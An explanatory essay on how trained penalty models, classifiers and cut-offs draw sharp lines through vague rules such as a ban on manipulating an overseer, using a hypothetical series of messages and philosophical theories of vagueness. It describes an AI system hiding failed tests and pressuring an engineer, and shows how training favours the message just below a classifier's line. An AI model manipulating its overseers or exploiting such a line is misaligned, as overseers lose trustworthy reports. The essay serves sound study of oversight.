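# How learned penalty models draw sharp lines through vague prohibitions

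## Vague prohibitions and the models that enforce them

A learned penalty model scores an AI system's outputs for a behaviour its developers want to prevent, so that further training can steer the system away from it. The developers usually state the prohibition in ordinary words, such as "Do not manipulate your overseer", where the overseer is the person who checks and approves what the system does. But "manipulate" has borderline cases, where it is unclear whether the word applies. The penalty model scores these messages too, and once someone chooses the score above which a message counts as prohibited, that threshold sharply divides the borderline cases into prohibited and permitted.

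Developers already write such rules. Anthropic has published a constitution describing how it wants its Claude models to behave. Its list of safe behaviours includes not attempting to deceive or manipulate the model's "principal hierarchy" (Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and the users) and influencing their beliefs and actions only by legitimate means. Legitimate means include sharing evidence and making appeals to emotion that are "accurate and relevant". Anthropic defines manipulation as influence by illegitimate means that bypass a person's rational agency. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) similarly defines manipulation as the harmful part of persuasion, which subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy, whereas rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the other person's scrutiny.

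These definitions help with the clear cases, but they replace one vague word with several, since an appeal can be more or less relevant and pressure can bypass someone's reasoning a little or a lot. Anthropic concedes that the question of which influence is manipulative "can get ethically complicated", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the difficulty of defining manipulation among the obstacles to monitoring for it.

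### Borderline cases, ignorance and ambiguity

Suppose an AI system has written a change to a company's payment software and asks an engineer for permission to install it. The system truthfully writes that 48 of 50 tests passed. The two failures appear only in an attached log, which the engineer can open but probably won't. A reviewer could know everything about the log, the failures and the engineer's reading habits and still be unable to say whether the message is manipulative.

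That makes the message what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* calls an absolute borderline case, one that no possible method of inquiry would settle. Most doubtful cases are doubtful only relative to some method. A mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese can calculate his body mass index, and if that leaves her unsure she can try a better measure. Whether two tests failed is a question of this sort, and checking the log settles it. A vague predicate is a word or phrase that still has unsettled cases after all such questions are answered. Philosophers disagree about why inquiry fails there, and some think there is a hidden fact in every case, but they can agree on this description.

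In practice, the two kinds of doubt are easy to confuse. *Agile Deliberation* (2025) reports five one-hour sessions in which professional content moderators looked for borderline images to help them define a category for an automated classifier. The moderators found the search slow and often frustrating, and many of the borderline cases involved cropped, blurred or partly hidden pictures. A better photograph would settle some of those cases, but it would not help with a picture that everyone can see clearly and still cannot classify.

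Ambiguity is different from vagueness. "Child" can mean somebody's offspring, of any age, or a young person. A speaker can clear up the ambiguity by saying which sense she meant, but the young-person sense is still vague, and she cannot make the word literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. "Manipulate" is also both ambiguous and vague. An engineer can manipulate a spreadsheet or a colleague, and specifying the second sense doesn't resolve the hard cases about colleagues. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) makes the same point with "harmful", which may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm and remains vague even when one of these is specified. Some sources use the terms differently. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science classes vagueness as a form of ambiguity, on the view that a vague word has many precise readings, but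 adds that these readings are close together (such as "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm" for "tall"), while the two meanings of "bat" are unrelated.

A precise reading of this kind is called a precisification. It makes a vague predicate sharp, so that every case falls inside or outside it. "Any message that leaves out a failed test" is a poor precisification of "manipulative message", since a message can report every test and still threaten the engineer's job. An admissible precisification classifies every clear case as before. It also preserves accepted connections between cases, such as that if one message is manipulative, any message worse in every relevant way is too. Many precisifications meet both conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people choose among them by how simple, conservative or fruitful they are, because nobody can establish that one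 is true.

### The message series and the sorites paradox

Suppose the system that wants its payment change approved can send any of 101 messages, numbered 0 to 100. In message 0, it puts the two failed tests at the top and tells the engineer that the decision can wait. With each later message, it reports slightly more selectively and presses slightly harder for approval. By message 100, it omits the failures, invents a deadline, and hints that the engineer will be blamed for any delay. Competent readers find messages up to 30 clearly acceptable and those above 70 clearly manipulative, but they hesitate and disagree over the messages in between. One trained penalty model flags every message above 52.

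The numbers 30 and 70 are chosen for convenience. Readers are as unsure where the hesitation begins as they are where the manipulation begins. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, which is vagueness about which cases count as borderline.

A series like this one generates a very old puzzle, the sorites paradox, from the Greek *soros*, a heap. Historians usually credit it to Eubulides of Miletus, a philosopher of the Megarian school who lived in the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding a single grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one, so it seems that a million grains do not make a heap either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), which its editors substantially revised in 2025, gives three conditions for such an argument. The cases must lie in order along a dimension that decides whether the word applies,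 neighbours must differ only slightly, and the word must be true at one end of the series and false at the other. The messages meet all three, and the argument runs as follows:

1. Message 0 is not manipulative.
2. For every number *n* from 0 to 99, if message *n* is not manipulative, then message *n* + 1 is not manipulative either.
3. Therefore message 100 is not manipulative.

Applying the second line a hundred times leads from the first line to the third. The reasoning is valid, but the conclusion is false. (The same reasoning can also run downwards from message 100, until it concludes that message 0 is manipulative.) The second line is appealing because a vague word seems to apply equally to any two cases that differ by a tiny amount, a property the philosopher Crispin Wright called tolerance. But there is good reason to reject the line, because, as the logician George Boolos pointed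 out, a premise of this form also directly implies absurdities, here that if message 0 is not manipulative, then message 100 isn't either.

But if the second line is false, classical logic implies that there is some number *n* such that message *n* is not manipulative and message *n* + 1 is. This seems to give "manipulative" a sharp boundary, even though the word is supposed to be vague. Epistemicists accept the boundary and hold that we cannot know where it is. Supervaluationists accept that there is such a number but deny that any particular number is the one.

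In a variant of the sorites known as the forced march, a competent speaker goes through the series one case at a time and has to give a verdict on each. Sooner or later the speaker will say "sort of", refuse to go on, or switch verdicts at a point they cannot defend and might not choose again tomorrow. The penalty model passes every message up to 52 and flags every message from 53 on, and will keep doing so until somebody retrains it or moves the cut-off. Its verdicts are not tolerant, so the second line of the argument is false of them and no paradox arises. The question is whether anything in the meaning of "manipulative" supports a change of verdict at exactly message 53.

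Vagueness does not depend on the sorites paradox. Asgeirsson observes in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy* that sorites arguments often serve just to show that a word has borderline cases. Even if somebody found the flaw in the argument, the engineer would still not know what to say about message 50.

### Classifiers, reward models and optimizers

A classifier is a trained model that scores how likely an input is to fall under a category. It learns the category from labelled examples, not from a written definition. In the usual arrangement for content moderation, which *Case as Judge* (2026) describes before proposing a different one, the label is 1 for a violation and 0 for a pass, and training reduces cross-entropy. For a single example, cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. It is about 0.1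 when that probability is 0.9, about 0.7 when it is 0.5, and about 2.3 when it is 0.1, so confident mistakes increase it most. There is no third label for borderline cases, so an annotator who is unsure about a message must label it 1 or 0, or leave it out.

The model outputs a score that may well climb smoothly along the series, say from 0.01 at message 0 to 0.99 at message 100. An input counts as prohibited if its score is above a cut-off. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people choose that cut-off partly for practical reasons. The learned line is the division between permitted and prohibited inputs that the model and the cut-off together produce.

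In 1907 the mathematician Émile Borel called questions about heaps "badly put, if one requires a yes or no answer" and proposed a probability curve in place of a step. A smooth score likewise avoids the sudden jump that a cut-off creates between neighbouring messages, but it is still perfectly precise. Scoring one borderline message 0.47 and the next 0.48 makes a finer distinction than any human reader would claim to draw.

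Institutions often want a yes or no even when a prohibition is vague. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour describe how an Iowa school district used ChatGPT in 2023 to screen its library for books that depict "sex acts", which a state law had prohibited. The Bible, they observe, is a classic borderline case, and a one-word answer hides that. They also grant that models must often settle on a single reading to be useful. Training is one example, because an algorithm that adjusts a system by its score needs a number for every output.

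That number often comes from a reward model, a trained model whose score is the target of further training. Developers usually build one from human comparisons. Annotators pick the better of two outputs, and the reward model learns to score that output higher. If annotators tend to mark down pushy messages, the reward model can learn a prohibition that no one stated. Developers can instead train a separate classifier for manipulation and subtract a penalty from the reward whenever it flags an output.

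An optimizer is any process that selects outputs, or changes a system, to raise a score. The simplest kind generates several candidate messages and sends the one that scores best. In reinforcement learning, the system produces messages, the reward model and the penalty model score them, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring messages more probable. This cycle repeats many times.

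Some invented figures show how a penalty affects the message series. The chance of approval rises steadily from 40 per cent for message 0 to 90 per cent for message 100, and an approval earns 100 points. Without a penalty, message 100 does best, averaging 90 points. A 60-point penalty on every message above 52 cuts message 100 to 30 points and message 53 to 6.5, while message 52, which the model does not flag, still averages 66. Training that raises the average score will therefore favour message 52. This doesn't require giving the system the line's location, only enough trials on both sides of it. A penalty of 20 points would leave message 100 with 70, still the best score. If the penalty grew gradually with the classifier's score, a different message might do best, but which one would still depend on the exact scores the model gives to borderline messages.

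### More than one scale

Real messages differ in several ways at once, so they do not line up on a single scale from 0 to 100. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulation in long conversations, has separate rules for fifteen strategies, including fabricating data, borrowing false authority and refusing to back down after the user has exposed an error. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) lists features of emotional manipulation, such as hidden intent and the exploitation of a person's weaknesses, and adds that an act can count as manipulation without having them all. The legal boundary between manipulation and lawful persuasion also depends on several factors. According to the law firm Wiggin, the European Union's guidelines on prohibited AI practices consider factors including transparency, the user's consent and whether the system's design undermines autonomy. Another firm, DLA Piper (2025),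 quotes the guidelines' description of lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotions as well as reason provided that it explains the system's objectives and how it works.

So the prohibition is vague both about how much of a feature is too much and about how the features weigh against each other. It isn't obvious, for example, whether a calm message with one invented figure is more manipulative than a frantic message in which everything is true. With many features, the learned line is something like a surface rather than a point on a scale, and different routes from a harmless message to a manipulative one will cross it at different places. An optimizer may find a route that no annotator thought to check. The single scale leaves this out and makes the line look easier to find and inspect than it would be in practice. But it keeps the gradual change in the messages and the abrupt change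 in the verdict, which the philosophical puzzle depends on.

The line at 52 raises two questions. The first is whether it could mark the start of manipulation correctly or incorrectly, is one of many acceptable ways to sharpen a word that has no exact boundary, or is merely an accident of the training data and the cut-off. The second is what happens when developers train a system against it, given that the engineer who reads message 52 sees nothing that sets it apart from message 53.

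## How training and deployment produce a sharp line

Developers who build a penalty model typically write a guideline, have annotators label examples using it, merge the labels where annotators disagree, train a model to predict the result, and then choose a cut-off. The guideline can stay vague throughout because the later steps make the line precise.

### From a guideline to labels

In many datasets, people supply the labels. For HateXplain, a public collection of 20,148 online posts, three crowdworkers marked each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) found that the three disagreed on 48.7 per cent of the training posts. In 405 of the 950 disputed posts in the test set, all three crowdworkers objected to the post but disagreed over whether it was hate speech or offensive.

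The annotators also highlighted the words that led them to their labels. Among pairs who labelled any of these 405 posts differently, 58.2 per cent shared at least half of all the words that either had highlighted, and some had highlighted exactly the same words. These disagreements look more like different thresholds than careless reading, although Muhumuza and colleagues concede that three annotators per post are too few to rule out mistakes.

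Developers then usually turn the three opinions into one label by majority vote. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, lists 48 whose makers settled disagreements this way. Suppose that 60 per cent of all potential annotators would call message 52 in the series manipulative. A developer who asks three of them at random gets a majority for "prohibited" about 65 per cent of the time, and one who asks 101 gets it about 98 per cent of the time. The larger panel gives a much better estimate of the split, but the label doesn't record it, so message 52 almost always gets the same label as message 100, which everybody agrees is manipulative.

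Developers can also produce labels without annotators. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trained classifiers to block help with chemical and other weapons. The developers listed restricted categories, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as listing common medications, then had a language model generate requests and answers to fit them. The labels come from what the developers told the model to write, so no annotator hesitates over them, and the hard decisions depend on how the model interprets the categories. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that when people use a model's labels as data, others can later treat the model's interpretation as the truth.

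### From labels to a score

Training with cross-entropy aims the score at the share of annotators who say "prohibited". Let q be that share for some message and p the score that the classifier gives it. If every annotator's label enters the training data separately, the average loss on the message is

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

The slope of this expression with respect to p is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the loss is lowest at p = q. If 60 per cent of annotators say "prohibited", a score of 0.6 minimises the loss.

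The same calculation applies to majority labels, so the target for message 52 becomes 0.65 with panels of three and 0.98 with panels of 101. Messages that split annotators evenly keep a target of 0.5, but the range of messages with middling scores shrinks.

Real models only roughly match these targets. Muhumuza and colleagues trained one model on majority labels and another on the actual splits, so that a two-to-one vote gave targets of 0.67 and 0.33. Both matched the majority label on about 80 per cent of the undisputed posts and 58 per cent of the disputed ones. These accuracy figures are hard to interpret, because three other annotators might well have reversed a two-to-one vote, so the models' confidence is more informative. When the majority-label model misclassified a post on the border between hateful and offensive, its average confidence was 0.71. The average was 0.65 for the model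 trained on splits and 0.50 for a third model with a separate output for each of 106 annotators.

Models trained on how annotators split may still barely reflect those splits in their scores. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, such models ranked a contested comment above a unanimous one only 1 to 8 percentage points more often than a simple baseline built on word counts.

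A score near 0.5 does not always indicate a borderline case. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that score an answer while the language model is still writing it. Two answers may share a clearly harmless opening before one of them turns harmful. Because each training label covers a whole exchange, ordinary cross-entropy pulls the score for the shared opening towards 0.5. That score reflects uncertainty about how the answer will continue, which a few more sentences would resolve. The researchers had to change the loss to prevent this pull towards 0.5.

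### From a score to a cut-off

Suppose a false alarm costs F, a miss costs M, and the score s is the chance that "prohibited" is the right verdict. Flagging a message then costs (1 − s)F on average, and passing it costs sM. Flagging is cheaper when sM is greater than (1 − s)F, which rearranges to

s > F / (F + M).

A borderline message may have no right verdict, and then it is unclear what a false alarm would be. But the formula still works if s is the share of annotators who would say "prohibited", F is how bad it is to overrule an annotator who would allow the message, and M is how bad it is to overrule one who would prohibit it.

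Suppose the score for message x is 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − 50)/5)). Message 30 then scores 0.02, message 50 scores 0.5 and message 70 scores 0.98. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the cut-off is 0.5, and the classifier flags everything above message 50. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off falls to 1/5, or 0.2, and the line moves to 50 − 5 ln 4, which is about 43, although the guideline, the trained model and the concept of manipulation are unchanged. The line at 52 would suit a developer who considers a false alarm between 1.5 and 1.8 times as bad as a miss.

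Merging votes also affects this step. If the developer had trained on majority labels from panels of three, weighting misses four times as heavily would move the line only to about 45, because fewer messages would have scores near the middle.

Google DeepMind researchers used a related method in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). They trained small classifiers on a Gemini model's internal activity to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the classifiers that Google has deployed. They chose the cut-off that minimized a weighted sum of error rates, with a weight of 50 on false alarms for ordinary requests and 5 on missed attacks. These weights apply to rates, so a single false alarm does not necessarily count ten times as much as a single miss. If the data held one attack for every thousand ordinary requests,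 a single miss would add a hundred times as much to the sum as a single false alarm.

Kramár and colleagues gave a weight of only 2 to false alarms on innocent security questions that resemble attacks, because they consider occasional mistakes there acceptable. These questions are the closest thing in the study to borderline cases. But according to the researchers' list of datasets, they chose the cut-off on validation data that contained ordinary requests and plain attacks and none of these questions. The weight of 2 therefore affected how they compared finished classifiers, not where they set the cut-off.

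At Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues set the cut-offs of classifiers guarding Claude models so that each refused 0.1 per cent of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Two of these classifiers refused 0.073 and 0.038 per cent of the queries in Anthropic's live traffic.

A budget for flagged messages makes the line depend on how often people send each message. If all 101 messages in the series are equally common, a developer who is willing to flag 30 per cent of them will put the line at 70. If messages 0 to 50 become twice as common, the same budget puts the line at 55, even though the meaning of the word and people's views of how bad each kind of mistake is have stayed the same. The line moves because the milder messages now make up more of the total.

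The cut-off also depends on what happens after a flag. In a later version of Anthropic's system, a classifier that needs little computation screens all traffic, and a better one examines whatever the first one flags. A false alarm at the first stage only uses some extra computing time, so Cunningham and colleagues set that cut-off low enough to catch the vast majority of attacks in their test collections. The first classifier passed on about 10 per cent of all traffic. It can therefore flag an exchange that the second classifier accepts under the same written rule.

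### Scores that contain no line

Not every penalty model works with a cut-off. A developer can subtract a penalty in proportion to the score, and a reward model that learns from comparisons doesn't have a natural place to put a line at all. The standard formula for such models comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards for two messages, the chance that an annotator prefers A to B is

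1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Training adjusts the rewards to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. If message 20 has a reward of 2 and message 60 a reward of 0.5, the formula gives an 82 per cent chance that an annotator prefers message 20. Adding 10 to both rewards leaves the difference at 1.5 and the chance at 82 per cent. The same holds for any constant c, since (r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B). A reward model and a copy with c added to every reward therefore fit any set of comparisons equally well, so a reward of zero does not mean "just barely permitted".

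An annotator who compares message 80 with message 90 can record that 80 is better, but not that both are manipulative. And because annotators normally compare answers to the same request, a developer could add a different constant to the model's scores for each request, and the model would fit the comparisons just as well. A single cut-off would then be strict for some requests and lax for others.

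A line appears when a developer adds a cut-off or when the score competes with other rewards. In the earlier example, every message above 52 lost a flat 60 points. Suppose the developer instead subtracts 60 times the classifier's score. The average total is then highest at message 35, where a little more pressure would add as much to the penalty as to the reward from approvals. That point depends on the balance between the two, so it moves if an approval becomes worth more.

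### Why some neighbours must get different verdicts

A yes/no classifier must give opposite verdicts on some pair of neighbouring messages. The proof assumes only that the classifier is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same verdict on the same message, and that it permits message 0 and flags message 100. Let k be the lowest-numbered message it flags. Such a message exists because the classifier flags message 100, and k is not 0 because the classifier permits message 0. The classifier therefore permits message k − 1 and flags its neighbour, message k.

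The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works or how carefully it was trained. More annotators or a better guideline could change k but not eliminate it. The proof also allows for more than one such pair, since an erratic classifier might flag message 48, permit message 49 and flag message 50 again.

Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov (2015), in *Classificatory Sorites, Probabilistic Supervenience, and Rule-Making*, prove a more general version for any system that responds consistently to its inputs, including a person answering questions. They add that anyone who can question such a system can find its boundary by repeatedly halving the range of cases. Seven tests are enough for the message series, starting with message 50, then 25 or 75 depending on the verdict.

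People who hesitate over a message may answer differently on different days. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov describe such people by the probability of each answer, which can change in small steps along the series. But counting every probability of one half or more as a "yes" brings back the sharp line. Majority voting among annotators has much the same effect.

### Models that judge from a written policy

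Some developers give a language model a written policy and have it label content directly. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) evaluates two models that do this with a policy supplied at the time of use. In an internal test, a model had to match the reference labels for several policies at once, and the two models did so for 46.3 and 43.6 per cent of inputs. The test is strict, since a model that was right 86 per cent of the time on each of five unrelated policies would score only about 47 per cent. OpenAI adds that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better. Someone also had to choose the reference labels, including those for borderline inputs, so the written policy did not remove the need to settle hard cases.

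When a model answers only "permitted" or "prohibited", its line lies wherever its answer changes, because the developer has no score on which to set a cut-off. If the model chooses its words partly at random, it may flag message 52 on one run and pass it on the next.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the wider phenomenon ambiguity collapse. It occurs when a language model settles on one interpretation of a term that has several legitimate ones, without the argument and negotiation through which people usually work out what such a term means. The researchers count vagueness as ambiguity, so ambiguity collapse also includes cases where a model forces a borderline case into a definite category.

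People and institutions settle vague terms all the time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that a model differs from a court because a court gives its reasons and its decisions can be appealed, whereas a model applies its interpretation to enormous numbers of cases and users tend to take its answer as final. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also discuss an experiment in which He and colleagues had several independently trained models apply rules from one of Anthropic's constitutions. The models disagreed about what counts as humanity's benefit in 85 per cent of scenarios. He and colleagues treat this as inconsistency and propose tighter rules. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think the disagreement reflects real differences between reasonable moral positions, and that full agreement might be more worrying because it would suggest only one correct reading.

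The paper is conceptual and does not measure how much harm any of this causes. The objection is also weaker against a penalty model than against a chatbot that advises a judge, because training can't proceed until something settles the borderline cases. But the complaint about accountability still applies. A developer who sets a cut-off of 0.2 can record the choice and defend it by pointing to the consequences. If a model that reads the policy changes its answer between messages 52 and 53, there may be no comparable decision to defend.

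### In what sense the line is arbitrary

Calling a line like this arbitrary can express several different complaints. One is that the concept does not justify the line. This is fair, at least if "manipulative" has no hidden boundary, because nothing anyone knows about manipulation favours 52 over 51. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov imagine three people who must agree on which numbers between 0 and 1 count as "close to 1". They accept that 1 is close, that 0 is not, and that any number larger than a close one is also close. These rules require a boundary somewhere but give no more reason to put it at 3/4 than at 3001/4000.

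The learned line has causes, so it is not arbitrary in the sense of being uncaused. These include the guideline, the choice of annotators, how their votes are counted, the loss, and either the weights given to different errors or the refusal budget. The random numbers at the start of training also affect the line, so another run might put it elsewhere. Someone with complete records of these causes could explain why the line fell at 52 and still have no reason to think that manipulation begins there.

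Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov reject a third complaint, that drawing the line at all is unreasonable. They describe such choices as unjustifiable but "unavoidable and rational", and compare the rule-maker to someone who has three different postcards to send to three people and no instructions about who should get which. In their view, the sorites paradox is persuasive partly because people assume that if no particular boundary can be justified, none can be drawn.

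A developer has more guidance than the sender of the postcards, because her view of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm rules out many lines. If she thinks a miss is between three and five times as bad, the formula gives a line between about 42 and 44.5. That range excludes 52 but includes both 43 and 44, and she can reasonably just pick one of those.

Treating misses as much worse than false alarms can also push the line out of the borderline region. If a miss counted as 3,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the line would fall near message 10, and the classifier would flag about twenty messages that competent readers find clearly acceptable. A developer might reasonably accept these false alarms if the possible harm were severe enough. But she would not be making "manipulative" more precise, because the line would misclassify clear cases.

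## Supervaluationism: the learned line as one permissible sharpening among many

If a developer could just as reasonably have drawn the line at 48 as at 52, then 52 is hardly a discovery about manipulation, but it isn't a mistake either. Supervaluationism is the theory of vagueness that fits this thought most directly. It holds that a sentence with vague terms is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making those terms precise, and false if it is false on every one. On the standard version, a sentence that is true on some and false on others is neither true nor false. Bas van Fraassen introduced the technique in the 1960s for other problems, such as names that refer to nothing. In *Vagueness, truth and logic* (1975), Kit Fine developed the version for vague language that later defenders and critics usually start from.

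### Truth on every admissible precisification

Fine asks what the correct logic of vague language is. He rejects adding a value such as "indefinite" to the usual truth tables, because the tables would still miss logical links between borderline cases. Messages 46 and 50 in the series are both borderline, but message 50 is more selective and more insistent. "Message 50 is manipulative and message 46 is not" is a possible view, since someone might draw the line between them. "Message 46 is manipulative and message 50 is not" could never be right. A truth table must still give both sentences the same value, because its result depends only on the values of the halves, which are all indefinite. Fine calls such links penumbral connections, the penumbra being the unclear region around a word's clear cases.

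He instead evaluates the whole sentence on each admissible precisification and compares the results. Suppose for now that there are only five, with cut-offs at 44, 48, 52, 57 and 63, and that each flags every message above its cut-off.

| Sentence | 44 | 48 | 52 | 57 | 63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message 50 is manipulative | true | true | false | false | false |
| Message 50 is not manipulative | false | false | true | true | true |
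| Message 50 is manipulative or it is not | true | true | true | true | true |
| Message 52 is the last acceptable one | false | false | true | false | false |
| Some message is the last acceptable one | true | true | true | true | true |

"Message 50 is manipulative or it is not" is true on all five cut-offs, so it is true, although neither half is true by itself. It is also true that some message is the last acceptable one, although nobody can truly say which. The sentence about messages 46 and 50 that could never be right is false on all five cut-offs, while the other sentence is true on the cut-off of 48 and false on the rest, so Fine's method can distinguish the two sentences and a truth table could not.

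Fine gives an argument, quoted in Dinis's *Old and New Approaches to the Sorites Paradox* (2017), that "Message 50 is manipulative" is neither true nor false. Making a sentence more precise should never change a truth value it already has. But we can sharpen "manipulative" in one way that makes the sentence true and in another that makes it false. If the sentence already had either truth value, one of these sharpenings would change it.

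The theory also blocks the sorites argument. If the cut-off is at 52, the argument's second line fails between messages 52 and 53. If it is at 57, the second line fails between 57 and 58, and it fails somewhere under every other permissible cut-off. The second line is therefore false, but it isn't true of any particular pair of messages that the reasoning breaks down there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a worry about "ontological honesty" here. A supervaluationist asserts that there is a last acceptable message, then, when pressed, adds that she doesn't mean there is really a sharp threshold.

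Supervaluationists use the word "definitely" to distinguish clear cases from borderline ones. Message 80 is definitely manipulative because it is manipulative on every admissible precisification. Message 50 is borderline because it is neither definitely manipulative nor definitely not manipulative.

This operator conflicts with some classical rules of reasoning, a problem that *Supervaluationism Without Gaps*, a draft paper by Roberts, explains with the example of a man who is borderline bald. The same problem arises for message 50 in the series. Suppose the message is manipulative. If truth is truth on every admissible precisification, it follows that the message is definitely manipulative. Suppose instead that it is not manipulative. Then it follows that it is definitely not manipulative. Since one or the other must hold, ordinary reasoning by cases would conclude that message 50 is either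 definitely manipulative or definitely not, which is false. Supervaluationists therefore have to restrict reasoning by cases, and a few other classical rules, when "definitely" is involved. They also reject a more familiar version of this inference, from "every message is either manipulative or not" to "there must be a correct label for each one."

### A test for a trained model

A developer can check whether a trained model's line is an admissible precisification. In the message series, the model must permit messages 0 to 30, flag messages 71 to 100, and never permit a message while flagging a milder one.

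There are about 1.1 trillion ways to mark the 40 borderline messages, 31 to 70, as permitted or prohibited, but only 41 of them satisfy the condition about order, one for each cut-off from 30 to 70. A classifier that flags message 48, permits 49 and flags 50 is not a permissible sharpening, even if it gets every clear case right. A classifier with its line near message 10 respects the order but is not permissible either, because it flags clearly acceptable messages.

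Before choosing a cut-off, a developer can check whether the score ever falls from one message to the next, worse one. If it never does, every cut-off will preserve the order of severity. If it falls anywhere, say from 0.55 at message 48 to 0.51 at message 49, a cut-off of 0.53 flags the milder message and permits the worse one.

Connections between words matter too. Suppose the developer trains a second classifier to recognise legitimate persuasion, and it accepts everything up to message 55. A line at 55 for "legitimate" and a line at 52 for "manipulative" might each be reasonable alone, but together they make messages 53 to 55 both legitimate and manipulative, which nobody who understands the words would accept. This is why Fine works with precisifications of an entire language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that psychologists may doubt anyone could commit to something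 so comprehensive, since many of these precisifications would be too complex to remember. A trained model supplies at least part of one, because it classifies any message it is given, including those its developers never considered.

The test is weaker for real messages, which differ in several ways at once, because it requires the model to rank one message above another only when the first is clearly worse. It allows either ranking of a calm message with one invented figure and a frantic but truthful one, so models can disagree about many such pairs and still pass.

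Passing would show that people could adopt the model's line without misusing the word. Whether trained models do pass has to be tested. But even a perfect result on the series would not show that the model had learned to recognise manipulation, because selective reporting and pressure increase together along the series. A model that responded only to pressure could pass and then permit a calm message full of invented test results.

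Passing would also give the developer no reason to prefer 52 to 48. "The last acceptable message is 52" and "The last acceptable message is 48" are each true on one of the five precisifications and false on the other four. A reason to choose between them has to come from outside the meaning of "manipulative", for example from how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar distinction that the philosopher Hrafn Asgeirsson makes about judges. A judge is no better placed than anyone else to say whether a borderline case is drunk driving, but someone who knows what the legislators were trying to achieve may be better placed to say whether it should count as drunk driving.

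MacFarlane, in *Vagueness as Indecision*, describes a new worker in an apple-sorting plant who learns by example which apples the supervisor calls large. The apples pass on a belt marked in millimetres, so the worker can already see their size. He learns from the examples how big an apple has to be to go in the supermarket crate. MacFarlane concludes that in calling an apple large we propose a shared plan for using the word, and that vagueness is indecision about where to draw the line. His theory is a rival to Fine's, but the example describes classifier training well. A label on message 50 records how one annotator would classify messages like it. It adds no fact about the tests, the log or the engineer, and another annotator who knew all the same facts could reasonably classify those messages differently.

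### Three readings of a score of 0.4

Suppose a classifier gives message 50 a score of 0.4. Two of the five cut-offs, 44 and 48, flag that message, so the score can be read as the share of admissible precisifications on which the message is manipulative. Iacona and Iaquinto (2025) develop this idea in *Quantitative supervaluationism*. They give each precisification a weight that measures how well it fits the word's meaning, and the weights add up to 1. The value of a sentence is the total weight of the precisifications on which it is true.

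With equal weights of 0.2, "Message 50 is manipulative" gets a share of 0.4. If the middle cut-offs fit the word better and the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the share is 0.3. If all 41 cut-offs from 30 to 70 count equally, it is 20/41, or about 0.49. The share therefore has no definite value until someone decides which precisifications to include and how to weight them.

Training can produce scores equal to the share of admissible precisifications that flag a message. If five annotators each apply one of the five cut-offs, and every label enters the data, the score that minimises cross-entropy for message 50 is 0.4. But scores and shares can differ in clear cases. Every admissible precisification flags messages 80 and 100, so the share for both is exactly 1, while a smooth score might be 0.95 at message 80 and 0.99 at message 100. The 0.05 shortfall at message 80 cannot come from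 the vagueness of "manipulative", and probably reflects annotators' slips or the model's own errors.

Williamson used clear cases like these to object to supervaluationism. If "David is braver than Saul" means that "David is brave" is truer than "Saul is brave", then "Saul is brave" cannot be fully true when David is braver, which is absurd. Iacona and Iaquinto reply that supervaluationists needn't define "braver" that way. Both men can be brave on every admissible precisification even if one is braver than the other, just as message 100 can be worse than message 80 when both are definitely manipulative.

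The 0.4 can also be read as a degree of truth, so that "Message 50 is manipulative" is 0.4 true. This is compatible with reading it as a weighted share, because a share can serve as a degree of truth. If degrees of truth are weighted shares, "Message 50 is manipulative and it is not" gets 0 and "Message 50 is manipulative or it is not" gets 1. The traditional rules for degrees of truth instead give "A and B" the lower of the two values and "A or B" the higher, which makes the contradiction 0.4 true and the disjunction only 0.6 true. Iacona and Iaquinto use an example from Williamson to show what is wrong with these rules. As a man drifts off, there is a moment when "He is awake" and "He is asleep" are equally true, but it is never half true that he is both. Iacona and Iaquinto leave open whether truth comes in degrees at all.

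If it does, weighted shares also explain why the sorites argument is so tempting. With all 41 cut-offs weighted equally, the claim that if message 52 is not manipulative then neither is message 53 fails only on the cut-off at 52, so it is 40/41 true, or about 0.98. The same goes for each of the 41 steps that start from messages 30 to 70, and the remaining steps are entirely true. In a valid argument, the conclusion can fall short of full truth by as much as all the premises' shortfalls combined. Here 41 shortfalls of 1/41 add up to 1, just enough to make the conclusion completely false. Iacona and Iaquinto compare this with a lottery of 1,000 tickets. Each ticket is very likely to lose, but it would be foolish to conclude that they all will.

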